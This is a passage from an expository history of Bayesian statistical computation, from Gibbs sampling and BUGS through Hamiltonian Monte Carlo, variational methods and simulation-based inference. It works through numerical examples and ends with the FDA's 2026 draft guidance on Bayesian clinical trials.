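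Quadrature could have handled the pumps too, since algebra removes the ten rates and leaves a function of b alone. The sampler has the advantage in larger models. For Novick's 22 colleges, with five coefficients each, the grid would have taken about 21 million years to compute. With suitable conjugate priors, one sweep of a Gibbs sampler for that model takes 25 draws: one for each college's set of coefficients, and one each for the coefficients' means, the matrix describing how they vary together, and the error variance. Ten thousand sweeps take 250,000 draws.

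The colleges problem had been even harder when the outcome was pass or fail. In 1993 James Albert and Siddhartha Chib dealt with such data by giving each person a hidden score with a normal distribution and treating a pass as a score above zero. Once the computer has drawn the hidden scores, the model is again a model for normally distributed scores.

Raiffa and Schlaifer had used conjugate priors to keep the whole posterior in a known family. In Gibbs sampling, conjugate priors are useful even when the whole posterior is not in a known family, because the method draws one unknown at a time and needs only the distribution of that unknown, given the others and the data, to be in one. When that distribution is not, a Metropolis step can replace the draw.

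### From a lecture in Quebec to BUGS

Robert and Casella heard Smith describe the general method at a workshop in Sherbrooke, Quebec, in June 1989, and recall that the audience was shocked by how general it was. In February 1991 a conference at Ohio State University devoted three days to sampling methods. In May 1992 four papers on the subject at the Royal Statistical Society drew 49 printed pages of discussion. Robert and Casella write that a great many problems once thought to be computational nightmares could now be solved easily.

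Users still had to work out the conditional distributions and write a program for each model. BUGS, short for Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling, did both. Its developers had started before Gelfand and Smith's paper came out, building on Geman and Geman's sampler and Pearl's work on networks. They presented the program at the 1991 Valencia meeting.

The program relies on the fact that, in a Bayesian network, a variable's distribution given all the others is proportional to its own probability table, given its parents, times the tables of its children. In Mr Holmes's network, the alarm's parents are burglary and earthquake and its child is the neighbour's call, so the radio report plays no part. Suppose the present state is no burglary, an earthquake and a call. The alarm then has a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for ringing and 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for not ringing, so the sampler makes it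 ring with probability 0.97.

A statistical model has the same kind of graph. For the pumps, arrows run from b to each λⱼ and from each λⱼ to the count sⱼ. The user describes the model one variable at a time, and BUGS finds the conditional distributions and draws from them. Adding an eleventh pump or another level to the hierarchy means changing a few lines of the description. AI researchers had found a compact way to write down large models, and statisticians now had a general way to compute with them.

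For the first time, Bayesians had an answer to Efron's point that Fisher's methods were easy and almost automatic.

### New difficulties

Unlike quadrature and Laplace's method, a Markov chain can run indefinitely, so the user has to decide when to stop. Gelfand and Smith left rules for this to future work. Hastings had already given an example of what can go wrong. He sampled from a normal distribution with mean zero, starting at 1 and allowing steps of at most 0.001. After 1,000 draws, his estimate of the mean was 1.001, with an estimated standard error of 0.002. The chain had hardly moved, so its values were close together and the standard error was far too small, leaving the estimate about 500 standard errors from the true mean.

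The Gibbs sampler has no step size to choose, but it can also get stuck. Suppose two yes/no unknowns are each equally likely to be yes or no, and they agree 9,999 times in 10,000. If both are "yes", the sampler redraws each one given the other, and changes it with probability 1/10,000. On average it takes 5,000 sweeps to get from "yes" to "no". The chance that a run of 1,000 sweeps never leaves its starting point is more than four in five, and the estimated probability of that starting value would then be one, when the true probability is one half. The theorems on hard networks apply to sampling too, and Dagum and Luby's puzzles lead to chains that get stuck in this way.

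Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin proposed in 1992 that users run several chains from widely scattered starting points and compare the variation between chains with the variation within each. One chain started at "yes" and another at "no" would clearly disagree. The check works only if the starting points cover all the regions that matter, and in a model with hundreds of unknowns nobody may know where those are. Leonard recalls that a chain could seem about to converge and then wander off again. He usually discarded the first thousand or so draws and treated the rest as ordinary random samples. Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent draws, and calculating a reliable standard error was itself a research problem.

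With Gibbs sampling, statisticians could also miss a bad prior. In the coaching problem, the prior 1/τ gives a posterior with infinite area, which is not a probability distribution. But each unknown still has a valid distribution given the others, so the sampler runs and produces plausible numbers. Anyone who tried to do the integral would have found the problem. In 1996, Jim Hobert and George Casella set out the conditions that rule it out. Robert and Casella note that it occurs only with priors of infinite total area, but that people often used such priors.

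The cancellation that makes sampling possible has a cost of its own, because Bayes factors compare models by their marginal likelihoods. A chain yields draws from the posterior without ever calculating that number, and getting it from the draws had been "extremely challenging", according to *Marginal likelihood from the Gibbs output* (1995). That paper's method rearranges Bayes' theorem:

p(x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | x),

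which holds at every value of θ. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, take θ = 0.5. The likelihood is 1/1024, the uniform prior is 1 and the height of the posterior is 1320/1024, so p(x) is 1/1320, as before. In a larger model, the Gibbs draws supply an estimate of the posterior's height at one chosen point.

### Counting the word "Bayesian"

Poirier (2006), in *The growth of Bayesian methods in statistics and economics since 1970*, searched journal articles published since 1970 for the words "Bayes" and "Bayesian" to measure the influence of Bayesian reasoning, and found growth in statistics. The count starts twenty years before Gelfand and Smith's paper, so growth over the whole period is not by itself evidence that MCMC caused it.

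A word count is a rough measure of use. It gives the same weight to articles that apply Bayesian inference, articles that attack it, and frequentist articles that mention a "Bayes rule" from Wald's decision theory or an "empirical Bayes" estimate, which takes its prior from the data. It also cannot distinguish statisticians who had always accepted priors and could now compute with them from those who changed their minds about priors because the methods had become useful.

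Bayesian work was already growing before 1990, when hardly any statisticians used MCMC. According to Tanner and Wong, the 1987 Valencia meeting had 64 papers, more than the number of people at the first meeting eight years earlier. Arguments for Bayesian inference had persuaded some statisticians, and the approximations of the 1980s had made a limited range of applications possible. The new algorithms then sped up this growth.

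Poirier found that the growth of Bayesian work in economics was largely in economic theory and mathematical economics, not in econometrics. A theorist may use Bayes' theorem to describe how buyers in a model learn about a product, which requires no data and often no computer. Econometricians, who did have data to analyse, were slower to change. They had the same computers as statisticians and could read the same papers, and Kloek, van Dijk and Zellner had been doing Bayesian computation in their field since the 1970s. Easier computation was therefore not enough on its own to make a field Bayesian.

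## The dispute after computation became cheap, 1995–2026

By 1995 a statistician with a desktop computer could fit hierarchical models that nobody could have fitted fifteen years earlier. Bayesian methods became ordinary in research, but most statisticians went on using frequentist ones, and the argument over priors continued. This suggests that hard integrals were not the main reason for avoiding Bayesian methods. The evidence is not conclusive, because textbooks, software and habits can take decades to change after the reason for them has gone.

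### Use in practice

David Moore of Purdue University opposed teaching Bayesian inference in a first statistics course. His *Bayes for Beginners* (1997) collected surveys of the methods people used. In one, published in 1995, each of the 103 statisticians at the US Department of Energy's national laboratories named the three techniques that had mattered most to their work. Only four mentioned Bayesian methods, although 37 had studied them at university. Of 441 psychiatry papers from 1980 that used statistics, one was Bayesian.

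Most of these surveys covered the years before MCMC spread, so they provide little evidence of its effect. In the more recent laboratory survey, nineteen of the statisticians put Bayesian methods among the three most important techniques missing from their training, which suggests interest in them.

Moore gave three other reasons for hesitating, and none of the four was the difficulty of the integrals. Beginners find conditional probability hard, and a course centred on inference leaves less time for working with real data. Bayesians had also not agreed on standard methods for standard problems, which Moore thought explained the lack of standard software.

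The coin example shows what Moore meant about standard methods, using calculations that each fit on one line. After seven heads in ten tosses, the posterior mean is 0.667 with a uniform prior, 0.682 with Jeffreys's prior, and 0.700 with a third common choice, proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)). If a machine has made ten items without a defect, the third prior gives no valid posterior, because the area under the resulting curve is infinite.

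The use of Bayesian methods grew after 1995. In *Bayesian astrostatistics*, the astronomer Thomas Loredo (2012) reports counts from a series of conferences on statistics in astronomy. Two of the 22 papers from the 1991 meeting were devoted to Bayesian methods, while 14 of the 32 invited talks featured them in 2011. But conference speakers are specialists, and Loredo wrote that astronomers in general did not yet use the methods widely.

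Efron, who edited an applied statistics journal, estimated around the same time that perhaps a quarter of its papers used Bayes' theorem. Most of these took their priors from formal rules of the kind Jeffreys had proposed rather than from genuine prior information, and a large majority of working statisticians did not fully accept such priors. Efron thought the new algorithms were partly responsible for the use of these priors. MCMC works with any prior in theory, but in practice it encourages convenient ones meant to add no information. Cheap computing therefore spread the form of Bayesian inference that Fisher had attacked.

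Gelman attributes the fall in the Bayesian share of statistics since about 2010 to the faster growth of statistics and machine learning as a whole. The number of Bayesian analyses kept rising.

### The arguments that remained

Little wrote in 2006 that computing had turned a weakness of Bayesian inference into a strength, and that the split between the schools was unresolved. He divided statisticians into frequentists, Bayesians, and pragmatists, who used whatever methods seemed to work and were the largest group.

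Little's examples need hardly any computing. In one, treatment A succeeds in 170 cases and fails in 2, while treatment B succeeds in 162 and fails in 9. Three standard frequentist tests of whether A is better give one-sided p-values of 0.016, 0.030 and 0.032, and frequentists disagree about which is right. With Jeffreys's prior, the posterior probability that A is worse is 0.013, but a different prior would change that figure.

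In another example, seven measurements have an average of 1 and a sample standard deviation of 1. The usual 95% interval for the true mean is 1 ± 0.92. If the experimenter knows that the true standard deviation, σ, is 1.5, the interval becomes 1 ± 1.11. If the experimenter knows only that σ is greater than 1.5, the interval should be wider still, and the Bayesian one, which uses the prior 1/σ cut off below 1.5, is 1 ± 1.45. The first interval, 1 ± 0.92, has exactly 95% coverage in repeated samples, although it is the narrowest of the three. A referee scoffed at calling it the frequentist answer, since it ignores the bound. Little replied that he knew of no interval that had exact coverage and also took proper account of the bound.

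Little's proposed compromise, calibrated Bayes, draws on work by George Box and Donald Rubin. The statistician uses Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions within a model, and frequentist ideas to decide whether the model is adequate. For the seven measurements, the statistician can simulate new samples from the fitted model and check how often their variance is as low as the observed value of 1. This happens about 6.5% of the time, which is unusual, but not unusual enough to reject the model. Rubin had checked his coaching model in a similar way.

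Cheap computing also led to new objections. *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (Gelman, 2008) sets out the case against Bayesian methods in the voice of an imagined opponent. Gelman is a Bayesian, and the piece began as an April Fool's joke, but he thought the arguments strong enough to accept in some settings. The opponent finds it suspicious that the convenient conjugate priors always turn out to be the right ones. He also rejects the exchangeability that hierarchical models assume, arguing that the 50 American states are not interchangeable. And he complains that Bayesian mathematics used to be clean, but with MCMC "you can't even be sure it's converged".

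### The bootstrap

Frequentists had come to rely on simulation as well. Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to measure the error of an estimate when no formula exists. In the simplest form of the bootstrap, the computer draws many new samples from the original one, with replacement, so that some observations appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats the estimate on each new sample, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate would vary.

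Efron used a variant of this method to estimate the share of the total variation in 22 students' test scores that lies along the main direction of the scatter of points. His interval for that share was 0.63 to 0.88.

1. Fit a bivariate normal distribution to the 22 pairs of scores by maximum likelihood. The estimated share is 0.793.
2. Simulate 22 new pairs from the fitted distribution and calculate the share again.
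3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times. Efron says that this was far more than he needed.
4. Correct for bias. Since 58% of the simulated values were above 0.793, the method tends to overestimate, so the smaller values receive more weight. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the reweighted values are the ends of the interval.

People often use simulated estimates without correcting them. Loredo found astronomers treating the raw estimates as a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. A region built this way can be skewed in the wrong direction. If the simulated estimates tend to fall above the value that produced them, the true value probably lies below the observed estimate. Loredo also pointed out that these astronomers wanted a probability distribution over the parameters, which only a Bayesian calculation supplies.

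### Comparing the costs

Loredo called it a misconception that Bayesian computation is harder than frequentist computation. He conceded that sampling a posterior by MCMC is harder than simulating data from a fitted model, as the bootstrap does, and that astronomers may underestimate how hard MCMC is to do well. But the bootstrap simulates data from the best-fitting model rather than the true one, so its intervals are approximate however long it runs, while the only error in MCMC comes from the limited number of draws.

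An exact frequentist interval must have at least its stated coverage for every possible value of the nuisance parameters. If a model has four that do not drop out of the calculation, trying 20 values of each gives 160,000 combinations, and simulating 10,000 data sets for each combination would take 1.6 billion fits. Averaging over possible data can therefore take as much computation as averaging over parameters.

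The table sets like against like.

| Aim | Frequentist calculation | Bayesian calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for the mean of normal data | One formula and one entry in Student's table | The same, with the prior 1/σ |
| Approximate intervals from a large sample | Find the peak of the likelihood and its second derivatives | Find the peak of the posterior and its second derivatives |
| More accurate intervals from a small sample, with no formula | Refit the model to thousands of simulated data sets | Take thousands of dependent draws from the posterior |

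Loredo recommends Laplace's approximation for the second row. It uses the same numbers from the same search and also lets the analyst average over nuisance parameters and compare models.

A frequentist can reply that many users need only the first two rows, and that Bayesians often go straight to the third. For a model of pass-or-fail outcomes with ten million records, maximizing the likelihood takes about ten passes through the data. An ordinary MCMC run of 10,000 draws takes at least 10,000 passes, and with so many records the answers will hardly differ. The bootstrap also has an advantage over MCMC because its simulated data sets are independent, so separate machines can process them at the same time, while the steps within a Markov chain must run in sequence.

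Loredo's case is strongest for models with a fixed, moderate number of parameters and modest amounts of data. He notes that models without a fixed number of parameters raise subtler issues. His comparison also leaves out the work of choosing a prior, which uses no computer time but may be the analyst's longest task.

### Newer ways to compute a posterior

The Metropolis algorithm moves in small random steps, so it is slow to explore a posterior with many unknowns. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which physicists published in 1987, uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. Green and colleagues describe it in terms of energy, with the negative logarithm of the posterior as the height of a landscape. The computer gives the current point a random push and follows its path in short steps. For a standard normal posterior, suppose the point starts at 2 and the push is zero. Six steps of length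 0.5 carry it to −1.99, on the other side of the peak. The total energy falls from 2 to 1.9985, so the algorithm accepts the move. If the energy had risen, it would sometimes have rejected the move, as the Metropolis algorithm does. The advantage over the Metropolis algorithm grows with the number of unknowns. For a posterior made of many similar, independent unknowns, having 10,000 times as many multiplies the steps needed by about 10,000 for the Metropolis algorithm and by about ten for the Hamiltonian one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is sensitive to the length and number of steps. A later version, the No-U-Turn Sampler, chooses the number automatically, and the free program Stan made it widely available.

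Variational approximation gives up sampling. The analyst picks a simple family of distributions, such as independent normal curves, and the computer searches for the member closest to the posterior. It can do this without the marginal likelihood, because

log p(x) = (lower bound for q) + (distance from q to the posterior),

where q is the approximating distribution. The left side does not depend on q, so raising the lower bound, which the computer can evaluate, must reduce the distance. This turns integration into maximisation and can be very fast, but the simple family may not fit. Suppose two unknowns each have a posterior standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The closest pair of independent normal curves has standard deviations of only 0.44. A stated 95% range then contains the unknown with a probability of about 61%, and running the computer for longer does not help.

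Some models, such as those of how populations branch and mix over thousands of generations, are easy to simulate but have a likelihood that nobody can evaluate. Approximate Bayesian computation, which geneticists developed in the late 1990s, draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with it, and keeps the value if the simulated data resemble the real data. For the coin, the analyst draws θ from the uniform prior, simulates ten tosses, and keeps θ if exactly seven land heads. This keeps about one draw in 11, and the kept values are draws from the exact posterior. Real genetic data would almost never be matched exactly, so the analyst accepts near matches on a few summary statistics and obtains an approximate posterior.

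A neural network can learn from all the simulations instead of discarding most of them. The computer draws many values of θ from the prior, simulates a data set from each, and trains the network to turn a data set into a probability distribution for θ. The training score rises when the distribution gives high probability to the value that produced the data, and the posterior has the best average score. In a million simulations of ten tosses, about 91,000 have seven heads, and the average θ among them is 0.667. A well-trained network that receives seven heads will therefore output a distribution close to Beta(8,4). Training takes a long time, but each new data set then needs only one pass through the network. The answer can be badly wrong if the real data look unlike anything in the simulations. The prior is also built into the network, so an analyst who prefers another one usually has to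 train again.

### What is still out of reach

Martin and colleagues list three kinds of problem that the early MCMC algorithms could not handle: likelihoods that cannot be evaluated, very many unknowns, and very large data sets. They divide the remedies into exact methods, whose error shrinks towards zero with more draws, and approximate methods, which estimate something other than the true posterior.

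When a likelihood is too difficult to compute exactly, the Metropolis rule can use a random estimate of it instead. If the estimate is right on average, the chain still settles on the exact posterior. But noisy estimates slow the chain down, because it may reject moves for a long time after an overestimate. More precise estimates reduce this problem but take more computation.

When a model has many unknowns, neighbouring draws are often strongly correlated. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 10,000 draws give only about as much information as 530 independent ones. Exact methods cannot handle neural networks. Even Laplace's approximation for a network with a million weights, small by the standards of 2026, needs a matrix with 500 billion different entries. The posterior also has many separate peaks, and the approximation's single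 normal curve can describe only one of them.

A Markov chain will eventually converge to the posterior, but for most realistic models the theorems don't give a useful limit on how many steps this takes. Dagum and Luby's results also make it unlikely that any method is fast for every model.

### Drug trials

Efron wrote that frequentists claim objectivity especially in contentious areas such as drug approval. A drug company would benefit from a favourable prior, and a rule with a fixed rate of false approvals gives the regulator some protection. The law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had long accepted Bayesian methods for certain products, but that these methods had played a limited part in the main trials of drugs.

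In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. The draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), cites REBYOTA as one precedent. REBYOTA prevents repeated infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile*. The main analysis of its final trial used a Bayesian model to include data from an earlier, smaller trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022. In announcing the draft, the FDA said that Bayesian methods may be especially valuable for rare diseases and for children, because few patients are available.

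A Bayesian trial succeeds if the posterior probability that the drug's effect exceeds a threshold is high enough, say above 0.975. The draft describes several ways to choose this cutoff. One is to set it so that a useless drug would pass no more than 2.5% of the time, which keeps Neyman and Pearson's standard and uses Bayes' theorem only as a tool. Another is to interpret the posterior probability directly, when the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence.

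The difference can be large. Suppose an earlier trial found that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, with a standard error of 2, and a new trial will have the same standard error. With a flat prior, the drug passes if the new trial shows a reduction of more than 3.92 points, exactly as in a frequentist test. If the earlier result is the prior, the posterior mean is the average of the two results and its standard deviation is 1.41, so a reduction of 1.54 points is enough. A useless drug would meet that lower threshold 22% of the time.

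The FDA recommends against using this increase to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier evidence. The prior in the example gives the drug only a 2.3% chance of being useless, so a calculation that assumes it is useless contradicts the prior. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University who advises the agency, makes the general point in slides for a talk, *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design*. He contrasts the chance of a positive result when there is no effect with the chance that there is no effect when the result is positive. Neyman and Pearson had left the second chance out of their theory of tests.

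The reply is that the earlier trial may be misleading. Companies start large trials after encouraging small ones, so the small ones tend to exaggerate the effect. The FDA asks companies to show that they did not select only favorable evidence, and it describes priors that give the earlier result less weight when the new data disagree with it. One such prior puts half its weight on the earlier result and half on a very wide curve, for example one centered on zero with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the new trial also finds that blood pressure falls by 4 points, the weight on the earlier result rises to 88%. If the new trial finds a rise of 3 points instead, that weight falls to 25%. Someone still has to choose the starting weights, which the FDA calls the main difficulty.

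*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, 2026) responded to the FDA's announcement by warning about biased priors. Oke recommends converting a prior into an equivalent set of data and examining those data as critically as the trial's own. In the blood pressure example, the prior counts for as much as the new trial. He also wants every report to include an analysis without an informative prior, and Bayesian results to supplement, not replace, conventional ones.

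The FDA's draft guidance has less than a page on computation and about nine on priors. It warns that a Markov chain may miss part of the posterior, and it asks companies to report the number of chains, the draws they discarded, the convergence checks, the code and the random seeds. The advice is not binding, and the trade newsletter Clinical Leader still described it as a draft in June 2026 (*FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, 2026).
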